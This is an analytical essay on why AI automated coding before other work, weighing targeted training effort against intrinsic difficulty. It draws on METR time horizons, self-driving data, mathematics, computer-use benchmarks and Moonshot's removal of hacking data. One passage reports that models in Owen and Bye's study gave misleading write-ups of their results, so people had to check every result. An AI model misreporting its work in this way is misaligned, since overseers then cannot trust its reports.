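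Small experiments can give feedback almost as quickly as running tests on a bug fix. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to the training code of a small language model over two days, or roughly one every four minutes. It kept about 20, which together made training about 11% faster. Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who wrote the code, had not found these improvements by hand. But a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and finding out requires another expensive training run.

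### Will research judgement yield to the same training?

The optimistic view is that research judgement is mostly prediction. A researcher chooses an experiment partly by guessing how it will turn out, and each finished experiment shows whether the guess was right. Agents now run so many experiments that a company could train a model on tens of thousands of recorded results, far more than a person could learn from in a career.

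Jaffe and Sherburn tested this kind of prediction on 1,173 experiments from four of their tasks. A model read the plan for an experiment and the scores of earlier ones, then predicted the next score. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030, which is slower than progress in coding. However, Jaffe and Sherburn think AI companies may not yet be training directly for this sort of judgement, and that progress could speed up if they start.

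Records of human decisions might also help. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained language models on academic journals' publication decisions, then tested whether models could judge the quality of research ideas in management. Eleven leading models did barely better than chance, while the specially trained ones showed judgement that both the leading models and human experts lacked. So the records contained useful information that ordinary training had missed. But the models learned what editors accept, which is not the same as learning which ideas will work.

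AI reviewers could be a third source of training scores. In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts did. If a model can recognise bad research better than it can avoid producing it, a company could use one copy to score another. Kirgis and colleagues warn that both papers in the study were bad, so the AI reviewers might have rejected good papers too. One of the outside reviewing tools also recommended accepting early drafts.

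Sceptics can reply that the most important decisions can never be scored easily or reliably. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared pairs of AI safety proposals. They discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores, and the benchmark kept only judgements they felt strongly about. Even then, their estimated agreement with each other was 77%. Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing, which would give 50%.

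For training, the 77% may be the bigger problem. A model trained on these judgements would learn one researcher's opinion on questions where another researcher might well disagree. The alternative is to carry out both proposals and see which was better, but that could take months for each pair, and the result would still depend partly on luck.

Both sides could be right about different decisions. Researchers choose the next experiment on a fixed question thousands of times, often with small models and results within hours. TasteVal shows that AI is already good at this, and more recorded results should make it better. Companies choose a major research direction much less often, and a year's work may produce only one ambiguous result. People set the problem in all three studies, so none of them tested how well AI chooses a direction. Whether AI learns to do this well probably depends on whether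 the judgement it learns from thousands of small experiments also works for a few very large ones.

### Faster research without an AI researcher

Research can speed up even if AI never learns to choose which research directions to pursue. Paleka argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* that a company can gain from automation without an autonomous AI researcher.

A researcher might, for example, choose a question in the afternoon, have a model plan and run 20 small experiments overnight, and switch to another approach in the morning if the results look hopeless. The model does the work that TasteVal measures, and the researcher decides when to give up on an approach, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents did badly. If Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 held for real research, one night of experiments would be as productive as more than two nights without the model.

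Most of the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 expected AI R&D to speed up significantly once AI could solve the engineering benchmarks of the time. Clark, replying to a reader of the newsletter Import AI, similarly expects companies to move faster and need less labour even in the pessimistic case, where AI keeps improving at engineering but hardly improves at research.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled as the best evidence that this is happening. It also notes that the estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

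Amdahl's law also applies to the checking that people still have to do. Owen and Bye had to examine every result their models reported, because the write-ups were misleading.

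## How could one separate training effort from intrinsic difficulty?

AI may be ahead at coding because AI companies have put more targeted effort (money, staff, data and computing power) into it than into most other work, or because coding is easier for AI to learn.

### The case that effort sets the order

Paleka argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* that coding agents came first because companies were working on coding. If that is right, automation of other jobs should catch up quickly once companies turn to them. Paleka expects a year or two in which public models perform far below their potential at tasks unrelated to AI R&D. Teachers and novelists would then experience automation more abruptly than AI researchers do.

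Some people inside the companies hold a similar view. In a May 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sholto Douglas of Anthropic when AI could do a person's taxes, including searching their email for receipts. Douglas replied that it depended on whether anyone at an AI company cared about the problem, and guessed that one person could solve it in a month. He thought the companies had far more promising projects than people to work on them. He also thought that researchers prefer to work on skills they admire, so competition mathematics and programming came before spreadsheets.

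Nobody has tested the claim that a month's work would be enough. Still, Douglas knew how Anthropic chose its projects, and he said many skills had received almost no attention there.

### Moravec's paradox and the case for difficulty

People find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but easy to pick out the cats in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining objects in photographs until the 2010s. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make computers do well on intelligence tests and very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement.

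Moravec's explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, so people are still bad at it. That makes it feel difficult to us, and it also means a machine doesn't need to be very good at it to beat us.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, works out what evolution could have improved. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, or about 100 terabytes at one byte each. That is 250,000 times the 400 megabytes Erdil gives for the human genome, so genes cannot specify what a person knows, though they can specify how the brain is laid out and how it learns. Evolution would have refined these most for skills that were both very old and very valuable for survival and reproduction. Communication is also old, but being good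 at it was of little use to an animal whose companions were bad at it.

People should differ little at skills that evolution has refined. In *How Close Are We to AGI?*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Erdil compared running with chess. Some people run two or three times as fast as others. Chess computers needed about 100,000 times as much computing power, as well as better software, to go from amateur to world champion level. Erdil therefore treats a large gap between typical and top performers, given equal training, as one sign that AI will learn a task early. In December 2024 this led to the prediction that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of research, including AI research, before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

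The prediction looks good for software engineering. But Moravec's paradox explains coding's lead over plumbing much better than its lead over bookkeeping, which is also a recent invention that requires little dexterity. To rank different kinds of desk work, Erdil has to consider other factors, including the length of a task, how clear the feedback is, and the amount of data, which is more plentiful for programming than for research. Erdil expects AI to take over short, self-contained jobs first, and to struggle with projects that require months of familiarity with one company. Much of customer support would then be automated early, and parts of software engineering late.

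*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* questions the paradox itself, because nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting share prices. Most of the remaining tasks are hard for one and easy for the other, so the paradox appears to hold. The paper concludes that the paradox mainly describes which tasks AI researchers find worth working on.

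The history of computer vision is another reason for caution. Vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning brought rapid progress around 2012. Most of the ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec wrote, but nobody had yet run them on powerful graphics chips. A skill can therefore look intrinsically hard for decades because the available hardware is inadequate.

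### Effort goes where it pays

Effort and difficulty may be impossible to separate cleanly, because companies choose projects partly by how easy they look. Douglas gave two reasons for Anthropic to concentrate on coding, calling it "immensely valuable" and "somewhat more tractable". Douglas thought using ordinary office software was only slightly harder to set up for training with feedback, and not fundamentally different from coding.

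Andrej Karpathy reached a similar conclusion in an April 2026 talk, transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026). He was trying to explain why a model that could reorganise 100,000 lines of code would also tell someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, leaving the car at home. The best explanation he could offer was that models do well on tasks that are "verifiable" and that "labs care" about. Companies could probably build many automatically checked training tasks that they have skipped because the resulting skills would be of little use.

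Even if every AI company published its spending on each skill, the data would be very hard to interpret. If the skills with the most spending had improved the fastest, the spending might have caused the progress, or companies might have put more money into skills they had seen were easier to improve.

Early success also attracts more effort. Douglas thought the value of a skill rises very steeply as a model gets close to mastering it, which gives a company a reason to keep working on coding and leave office software for later. A small initial difference in difficulty or preference could grow into a large difference in spending.

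The choice of what to measure causes a similar problem. Erdil pointed out on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that people build a benchmark when they think AI will soon make progress on it, and that AI companies pay for benchmarks for the same reason. For example, nobody tested whether GPT-4 could cook a meal. As a result, good records of progress exist mostly in fields where somebody expected it.

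Even published measures of difficulty can reflect training effort. Epoch AI's index of model ability rates how hard a test is by how well AI models do on it. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) explains that this measures difficulty for AI relative to other models, not for people. If every company neglected bookkeeping, a bookkeeping test would look hard on this scale even if bookkeeping were not intrinsically hard for AI.

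### An invented example

A small model makes the disagreement more precise. All its numbers are invented, and it is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that a model's ability at a task starts at zero and grows each year by

G + kE

where G is general progress that helps with every task, E is targeted effort on this task, and k is how much ability a unit of effort buys. AI automates the task when its ability reaches a threshold, D, which takes D / (G + kE) years.

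Suppose G is 1. Coding has a higher threshold than bookkeeping (D = 6 versus 5), but effort on it is twice as productive (k = 2 versus 1). If companies put one unit of effort a year into coding and 0.2 into bookkeeping, coding ability grows by 3 a year and bookkeeping ability by 1.2.

| Assumption | Coding | Bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| Companies favour coding | 2.0 years | 4.2 years |
| Equal effort (E = 0.6 for both) | 2.7 years | 3.1 years |
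| Equal effort, equally productive (k = 1 for both) | 3.75 years | 3.1 years |

Coding reaches its threshold more than two years before bookkeeping, although bookkeeping's threshold is lower. Dividing the same total effort equally between the two fields removes most of that lead, but coding still comes first. Bookkeeping comes first only if effort is also equally productive in both fields. With k unchanged, bookkeeping would need 1.5 units of effort a year, 50% more than coding received, to match coding's original time of two years.

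The model also shows why companies would not choose to divide their effort equally. If each skill starts with 0.6 units of effort a year, adding 0.1 units a year would bring coding forward by 0.23 years or bookkeeping by 0.18. A company that wanted the quickest result would put the extra effort into coding, even if it valued both skills the same.

The size of G also matters. With G at zero, coding would take 3 years and bookkeeping 25, so neglecting a field would greatly delay it. With G at 10, targeted effort would hardly matter, since both would take about half a year, with bookkeeping done slightly sooner because its threshold is lower.

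It is hard to tell how large G is. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes an analysis in which a single dimension captured about half the variation in models' benchmark scores, because models that did well on one test tended to do well on others. One underlying ability may improve everything, which would mean a large G. Or developers may work separately on each skill because customers want all of them, which would mean a small G and a lot of effort on many skills. Scores would look much the same either way, and Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* still listed this as an open question in August 2026.

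### Whether k is part of difficulty

Most of what makes coding suitable for training belongs in k. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy lists three conditions for an AI to practise a task, similar to Wei's: it must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score for each one. Fixing a broken program meets all three. Preparing a set of accounts meets the first two, since a computer can copy accounts as easily as a program, but scoring the result still requires somebody who knows whether a hotel bill was a business expense. Existing data also raises k, because it makes a model's first successes possible.

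People who accept every number in the example can still disagree about whether coding is easier than bookkeeping, partly because they can differ on whether k is part of difficulty. If difficulty means only the threshold, coding is harder, and it came first because of effort and k. If difficulty means how long a task would take with equal spending, coding is easier, because it would take 2.7 years and bookkeeping would take 3.1.

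"Equal data" has the same ambiguity, since it could mean equal spending or equal numbers of tasks. A company with $10,000 to spend on practice tasks could make about 200,000 artificial bugs at 5 cents each, but only 100 office tasks if the imitation websites for them cost $100 per task. Equal spending would therefore give the model 2,000 times as many coding tasks. A comparison at equal spending counts the cost of data as part of difficulty, which a comparison at equal numbers of tasks would leave out.

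For forecasting, it is more useful to ask what could change k. It depends partly on the task, since it may take months to find out whether a research direction was wise. It also depends on history, since programmers happened to publish their work with its tests. Companies can also pay to raise it. Karpathy thinks almost everything can be made checkable to some extent, for example by having a panel of AI models judge a piece of writing. If a company paid accountants to create enough scored examples to raise bookkeeping's k to 2, then with 0.6 units of effort bookkeeping would be automated after 2.3 years, sooner than coding. The effect of the effort spent on those examples would then look like low intrinsic difficulty.

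### Observations that would separate the views

The table shows what each position predicts. Each prediction describes a strong version of the position, and most researchers would accept some mixture.

| Observation | If effort sets the order | If difficulty sets the order | If effort follows data and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spending on unlike fields | Coding's lead mostly disappears | Coding stays well ahead | The lead shrinks, and closes only if the other field gets good data and checks |
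| Removal of targeted coding data | Coding falls back to the level of other work | Coding stays ahead | Coding loses part of its lead but still benefits from public code |
| Fast progress without targeting | Rare | Common on easy tasks | Mostly where useful data already exists |
| Slow progress despite heavy spending | Rare | Common on hard tasks | Mostly where data is poor or checking is slow |

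One approach is to give each field equal training, which researchers have tried in small experiments. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes training the same small Qwen model with the same reinforcement learning (RL) method on 5,000 problems each from mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, with eight attempts per problem. This controls the RL well, but a computer can check the answers in all four fields, so the experiment leaves out the main difference between coding and a field like management.

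Pretraining also gives some fields a head start. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that models improved substantially at mathematics, code and science, which pretraining covers well, when RL included problems from other fields. In fields with weaker coverage, models were hard to improve without RL problems from those fields. Giving each field the same amount of RL therefore equalizes training effort only if pretraining is also equal.

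Karpathy recalls reading that GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5 because somebody at OpenAI had added a huge amount of chess data to pretraining. A company could test such a claim by training two otherwise identical models, one with the data and one without.

To separate the two for coding, an AI company would have to remove training data in two steps. First, it would remove the coding tasks it had bought or made but keep the public code. If the model still did best at coding, the company's own effort could not fully explain the lead. The company would then cut the public code until the training data contained no more code than bookkeeping material. If coding still led, that would be good evidence that programming itself is easier to learn. The experiment would be expensive at full scale, and a small model might give a different result.

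**Progress without targeting.** Fast improvement at a task that no company trained for would be evidence of a large G or a low threshold. Companies keep their training data secret, so it is hard to know what they trained for. Epoch AI therefore tests models on puzzles from a game it has not named, which companies are unlikely to have targeted. Models have improved at these puzzles.

Such progress may also transfer from a related skill. If each unit of effort on coding in the invented example also added 0.5 to bookkeeping, bookkeeping would be automated after 2.9 years instead of 4.2, with no extra spending on it. A good test therefore needs a task that has little in common with coding.

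**Slow progress despite spending** is the best evidence that a task is difficult, because companies tend to choose easy projects, which biases the evidence the other way. But a low k and a high D both look like failure if researchers record only whether AI can do the whole job. They need a measure of partial progress to tell whether effort is achieving nothing or the model is improving steadily towards a distant threshold. They also need to know that the money went on sensible training, since a company can spend a lot on bad data.

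Comparing companies' models on the same task can partly separate the two without a new experiment. The task is equally difficult for every company, so a difference between their models is more likely to reflect the companies' choices. According to Epoch AI, Claude models have mostly done better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general scores would predict, although the gap in mathematics may be closing and was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The overall pattern fits Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on coding, but Epoch AI had no figures for Anthropic's spending. The comparison can't explain why coding leads bookkeeping, because every leading company has put a lot of effort into coding.

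A change in effort over time could be more informative. Suppose bookkeeping ability grows by 1.2 a year with 0.2 units of effort, and by 1.6 a year after a company raises its effort to 0.6. The extra 0.4 units of effort added 0.4 to yearly growth, so k, the growth per unit of effort, is 1. General progress, G, accounts for the remaining 1.0 a year. This calculation assumes that G stayed the same, which is doubtful because a new training method can speed up progress in every field at once. Researchers would therefore need to compare bookkeeping with a similar field where effort had not changed. AI companies' recent purchases of office simulations could make this comparison possible if the companies published what they spent on each field and when.

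## What do other fields show about effort and difficulty?

AI companies don't publish what they spend on each skill, but some fields have clearly received a great deal of money or earned very little. The broadest comparison of AI progress across fields is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025. Since then, self-driving, mathematics, computer use and hacking have provided more evidence about how much effort matters.

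### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

METR worked mostly from scores that others had already published. It chose nine benchmarks for which it could estimate how long each task takes a person, then fitted nearly the same curve that it uses for software. On this curve, a model's chance of success at a task is

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

where t is the time a person needs and h is the model's time horizon. The chance of guessing the right answer is c, which is 1/4 for a question with four options and zero for a question with none. β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It was about 0.6 in METR's software tests, so doubling the length of a task divided the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. Where METR had only a model's average score, it assumed that β was 0.6 in the new field too, and worked out which h would produce that score.

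Some of the human times were rough guesses. For one mathematics benchmark, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself solving sample problems. For competitive programming, he used typical times from job interview practice.

Models were about as good at mathematics and science questions as at programming. Horizons in all three fields were between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. In computer use, which means operating websites and desktop programs as a person would, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

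In 2025 coding was ahead of office work and driving, but not mathematics. AI also improved at similar rates in coding and computer use, which is some evidence against the view that effort determines which fields are automated first. If targeted effort caused most of the improvement, and companies put more of it into coding, coding should have improved faster. But METR's estimate for computer use was very uncertain, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they were already spending on computer use.

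METR also mentions three games that computers mastered at different times. A chess program beat the best human players in 1997, but Go programs didn't do so until 2016, and poker programs until 2017 to 2019. In all three games, a computer can tell who has won, so differences in checking cannot explain a gap of about 20 years. METR attributes the delay in Go to the game's enormous number of possible positions, an example of intrinsic difficulty.

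### Self-driving cars

Investors have spent heavily on self-driving cars for many years. Efrati's *Money Pit*, an early tally, found that 30 companies had spent at least $16 billion on them and had little or no revenue from it. Alphabet's Waymo raised another $16 billion in February 2026 (Liedtke, 2026, *Google raises another $16 billion for self-driving taxi unit Waymo*). Private equity investment in self-driving came to $23.26 billion in the first four months of 2026, more than twice the total for 2025 (Vidal and Gupta, 2026).

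To measure progress, METR used a website where Tesla owners report "disengagements", when a driver takes over from the software. It assumed speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and weighted city and highway miles equally. It then multiplied the average time between disengagements by ln 2, about 0.69, to get the time within which software that fails at a constant rate has a 50% chance of failing.

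In July 2025, the site showed a critical disengagement roughly every 340 miles, according to Fortune (2025). At METR's assumed speeds, 340 miles takes 8.5 hours, which gives a 50% time horizon of about 5.9 hours. METR's own figures may differ, since it does not say that it counted only critical disengagements. The 5.9-hour horizon is several times the horizon for software tasks at the time, but the car still needed a person watching the road.

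Unlike a coding agent, a driverless taxi has to succeed almost every time. A car that averages 340 miles per critical disengagement would have one in about every 34 trips of 10 miles. Roth estimates in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* that Waymo removed its safety drivers when its cars averaged the equivalent of about 48,000 miles per critical disengagement, or one in every 4,800 trips.

Getting from 340 miles to 48,000 takes about seven doublings, or 12 years at 0.6 doublings a year. Software horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, according to METR (2026). At that rate, seven doublings would take about two and a half years. Driving has therefore come late both because its threshold is high and because progress towards it has been slow.

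Progress has probably sped up since METR's comparison. By June 2026, Tesla's software was averaging about 1,950 miles per critical disengagement. Roth fitted a trend that gives most weight to recent versions and found a doubling time of about 12 months, compared with METR's 20. The fit uses only six points, and the data come from volunteers. A small number of early drives briefly put one version's figure at 9,300 city miles.

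*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical analysis of reports to the US road safety regulator, found that crashes with Tesla's self-driving software had increased faster than miles driven. Part of the reason may be that people now use the software more in cities, where driving is harder. City driving rose from 36% to 42% of miles in a year.

Waymo has got much further. Its driverless service had expanded to 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its cars took ten years to cover their first 10 million autonomous miles and one more year to cover the next 10 million. By August 2026 they had covered more than 200 million (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). In California, Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter, its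 lowest rate in seven quarters (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its remote staff still helped the cars about five times per 1,000 miles.

METR thought that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla in 2025, but could not measure the gap because Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data. The slow rate of 0.6 doublings a year therefore describes only Tesla and may not apply to self-driving as a whole.

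Self-driving software also becomes harder to test as it improves, because failures become rarer. A company whose cars fail once every 48,000 miles has to drive about 480,000 miles to see ten failures. In the Tesla data, 76% of testers' records for the latest major version contained no critical disengagement. A company that trains coding agents, by contrast, can write harder tasks when its model passes the old ones.

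Self-driving is fairly strong evidence that money alone does not make AI learn a skill early. It suggests that difficulty matters, because the required level of performance is very high, and to a lesser extent that slow checking does too. The main uncertainty is how much of the money went towards improving the software, since the totals also cover cars, sensors and running a taxi service. Much of the early spending also came before current AI methods existed, so it may have bought less progress than the same money would today.

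### Mathematics

Few customers buy proofs, but AI has improved at mathematics about as fast as at anything AI companies sell. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of problems that can take professional mathematicians a long time to solve. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Two Claude models had already scored 87.8%, so one company's unusual commitment doesn't explain the progress.

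Models have also proved new results. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently reduced that bound to 240. Astra helped reduce it to 186. A company could not have trained Astra on the answer, because nobody knew it.

The speed of AI progress in mathematics is strong evidence that AI can improve quickly at a task without revenue driving it. It fits well with the explanation based on data and checking, since a computer can compare a final number with the right answer, or check a whole proof if the model writes it in a formal language. It also fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers often find easy what people find hard, and the reverse.

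Mathematics is much less useful for deciding between effort and difficulty. AI companies chose to work on it, as Epoch AI and Douglas both noted. Skill at mathematics might also help with AI research, which would give companies a strategic reason to train it. Nobody outside the companies knows whether mathematics received a tenth as much computing power as coding or more than coding. If it received only a tenth, AI's rapid progress would mean that mathematics is very easy to learn, but if it received more, the progress would need no special explanation.

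### Computer use

Computer use is the best test of whether companies can close a gap in AI ability by spending money on it. In early 2025, AI models were much worse at using computers than at coding, and companies have since bought many replica websites and simulated offices to train them.

On short tasks, models have caught up with people. The original OSWorld benchmark has jobs such as adding page numbers to a document, which take a person about two minutes. People completed 72% of them. By August 2026 the best agent had reached 90.2% on an updated version, and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Epoch AI warns that the tasks have changed over time, so old and new scores are hard to compare, but an improvement this large is probably real.

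Part of the original gap may have been a fairly ordinary engineering problem. OSWorld examined a sample of failures and found that more than 75% involved a mouse click in the wrong place, often after the agent had made a good plan. Better vision and tools could fix that without making the model much better at office work.

Longer tasks remain much harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's policy, finding the right amounts in a pile of receipts and tracing the payments through an email account and a bank. It also has to find employee details in an old report, ask the user about an inconsistency and account for a new email that changes the claim while it works. In June 2026, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of the tasks.

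METR's curve can turn such scores into approximate time horizons. For example, a model that completes 32% of the tasks has odds of 0.47. If β is 0.6 and all the tasks take 96 minutes, the model would have a 50% chance on tasks about 1.26 doublings shorter, or 40 minutes long. The last two scores in the table come from Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Approximate 50% horizon |
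|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 11 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 20 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 40 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (modified tasks and scoring) | 41.7% | 65 minutes |

METR's tests in November found a time horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week, for software tasks. That is 60 times Muse Spark's horizon for computer use and 37 times Fable 5.1's. In early 2025 the software horizon was about 50 times the computer-use horizon, so computer use has improved about as fast as coding but has not caught up.

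These horizons could easily be wrong by a factor of three. They may be too low, because an agent gets full credit only if it passes all of a task's checks, which average 27, and because the developers tried to write tasks that current agents would struggle with. They may also be too high, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of the tasks that take under 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

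According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents fail because they forget conditions, miss information that arrives partway through a task, guess when they should ask the user, and don't check the result. Poor clicking or coding is no longer the main cause. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. These would also be weaknesses in a researcher or an office manager, which suggests that models lack something broader than practice with office software.

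Training tasks for office work are also harder to produce, partly because most records of it are private. *OSWorld 2.0* used a language model to suggest tasks, but many had unrealistic files, unrelated steps or loopholes that an agent could exploit, so a small trained team wrote about 90% of the tasks by hand. By contrast, artificial bugs for coding practice cost a few cents each.

Targeted effort seems to help. OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Astra "targeted training for professional environments", and Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also better than Sol at many other things, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from that training.

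Computer use is moderate evidence that effort produces less progress in office work than in coding, because data and checks are harder to create. It is weaker evidence that office work is intrinsically difficult. Companies also spent more on coding during this period, and without knowing the amounts, we can't tell how fast computer use would have improved on an equal budget. Computer use might also have fallen further behind if nobody had bought the replica websites.

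### Hacking, and what training on code does for other skills

If companies could teach a model one skill without affecting any others, the order in which models gained skills would depend heavily on what the companies chose to teach. Researchers have tested whether skills can be isolated in this way by training models on code and measuring what else improved.

An early experiment, *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2024), compared small models pretrained only on ordinary text with models also pretrained on code. The models had between 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have now. Adding code improved scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and on general knowledge by up to 4.2%, but coding scores rose far more, by as much as twelvefold.

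*SWE-RL* (Yuxiang Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether skills learned through reinforcement learning (RL) transfer to other subjects. The researchers gave a Llama model with 70 billion parameters real software problems and scored each attempt by how closely it matched the programmers' actual fix. The model improved at coding, mathematics and general language tests, even though this stage of training included no mathematics problems. When the researchers trained a similar model to imitate examples instead, its results outside software repair got worse on average. Transfer may therefore depend on the training method as well as the subject.

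In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot provided evidence from a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before releasing it, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to reduce misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

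The score rose by 57.5 points from one model to the next with the hacking material and by 48 points without it, so about 83% of the improvement remained. That figure is a little too high, because a score of 90.5% leaves little room to rise further. On the logarithmic scale that METR's curve uses, about 73% remained. By either measure, most of the gain did not depend on the material that Moonshot removed.

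The most likely explanation is that hacking uses many of the same skills as programming. To break into a system, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, work out where it could fail, write a program that exploits the fault, and debug it until it works. Moonshot AI advertises major advances in coding in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company used substantially more RL than before, across hundreds of kinds of task.

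This is good evidence of transfer from closely related training, though the experiment wasn't clean. Maier infers that K3.1 Pro has the same base model as K3. If so, it would still have whatever the base model learned about security in pretraining. Moonshot may also have missed some hacking material in the later stages. It is unclear how much hacking material went into K3, so the comparison with that older model could be misleading. And hacking is so similar to programming that we can infer little from the result about bookkeeping or nursing.

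Strong transfer between skills would weaken the claim that effort alone sets the order in which tasks are automated. Suppose a company puts ten units of effort into coding and one into bookkeeping. If nothing transfers, coding gets ten times as much useful training. If each unit spent on one skill is worth half a unit to the other, coding gets the equivalent of 10.5 units and bookkeeping gets 6, so the ratio is less than two. If nine-tenths transfers, they get 10.9 and 10. A large gap between the two skills would then have to come from the tasks themselves or the data available for them, rather than from the company's preference for coding.

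A company's effort helps explain why AI improves at all, even if the company aimed that effort at coding. It does less to explain why one skill arrives before another, because the order would then depend on how much each skill has in common with code, which a company cannot choose.

In practice, transfer is limited. In January 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon on software tasks at nearly five hours. A slightly older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Computer use falls between hacking and making coffee. In the *OSWorld 2.0* tests, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort writing code and working directly with files or other programs, rather than clicking through menus. This worked well on tasks with a clear structure, but less well when important conditions appeared only on the screen.

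### Which tasks become benchmarks

Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks, which rarely cover work that is hard to check, as Wei noted. METR adds that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to use for RL. The benchmarks it compared mostly lack the skills required for management and nursing, which it calls the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

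Erdil's point that people build benchmarks where they expect progress soon also applies to how they choose individual tasks. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly creates tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years.

Even benchmarks for messy office work leave out the most ambiguous tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* excludes tasks that remained ambiguous after revision, because they could not be scored reliably. But office workers often have to decide what an ambiguous request means.

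The choice of tasks can also distort results within a single field. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's older software tests included only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths, and many of the longer ones came from cybersecurity contests. A company could therefore raise its measured horizon by training its model on such contests, without improving it nearly as much at ordinary programming.

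Driving was the only field in METR's comparison with data from everyday use instead of a benchmark, and it had the slowest growth. One field, with figures from a single carmaker, is not enough to show that benchmarks exaggerate the speed of progress. But if they do, the gap between coding and most other work could be larger than these comparisons suggest.

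## What follows for forecasts, and can companies change the order?

Many AI forecasts start from coding because it is one of the best-measured kinds of work. If coding is far ahead of most other work in automation, these forecasts will give dates that are too early for everything else, unless other fields catch up quickly. How quickly they catch up depends on why coding is ahead.

### Reading coding progress as progress in everything

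By the spring of 2025, the best models had about a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a person an hour. Yet people were still writing their own emails, most of which take less than an hour. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) attributes this partly to the choice of tasks used to measure time horizons. A time horizon measured on chess would have suggested that the computers of the early 1990s could do hours or days of human work. By some measures, remote work makes up only about 35% of the tasks in the American economy, and software is a fraction of that.

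Many jobs also require AI to succeed far more than half the time. Ho estimated that raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% would shorten a time horizon roughly a hundredfold. That would cut the 40-hour software horizon of November 2026 to about 24 minutes. METR warns that measuring a 99% horizon reliably would require a much larger set of tasks, but agrees that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

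An email may also depend on a conversation that the AI never heard. Recording people's conversations could solve this, but would create privacy and security problems. All the tasks in METR's original set were self-contained, whereas most projects that last for months involve working with other people. A longer time horizon on software tasks therefore does not show that AI has become better at working with others.

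### How the AI Futures Project dates its milestones

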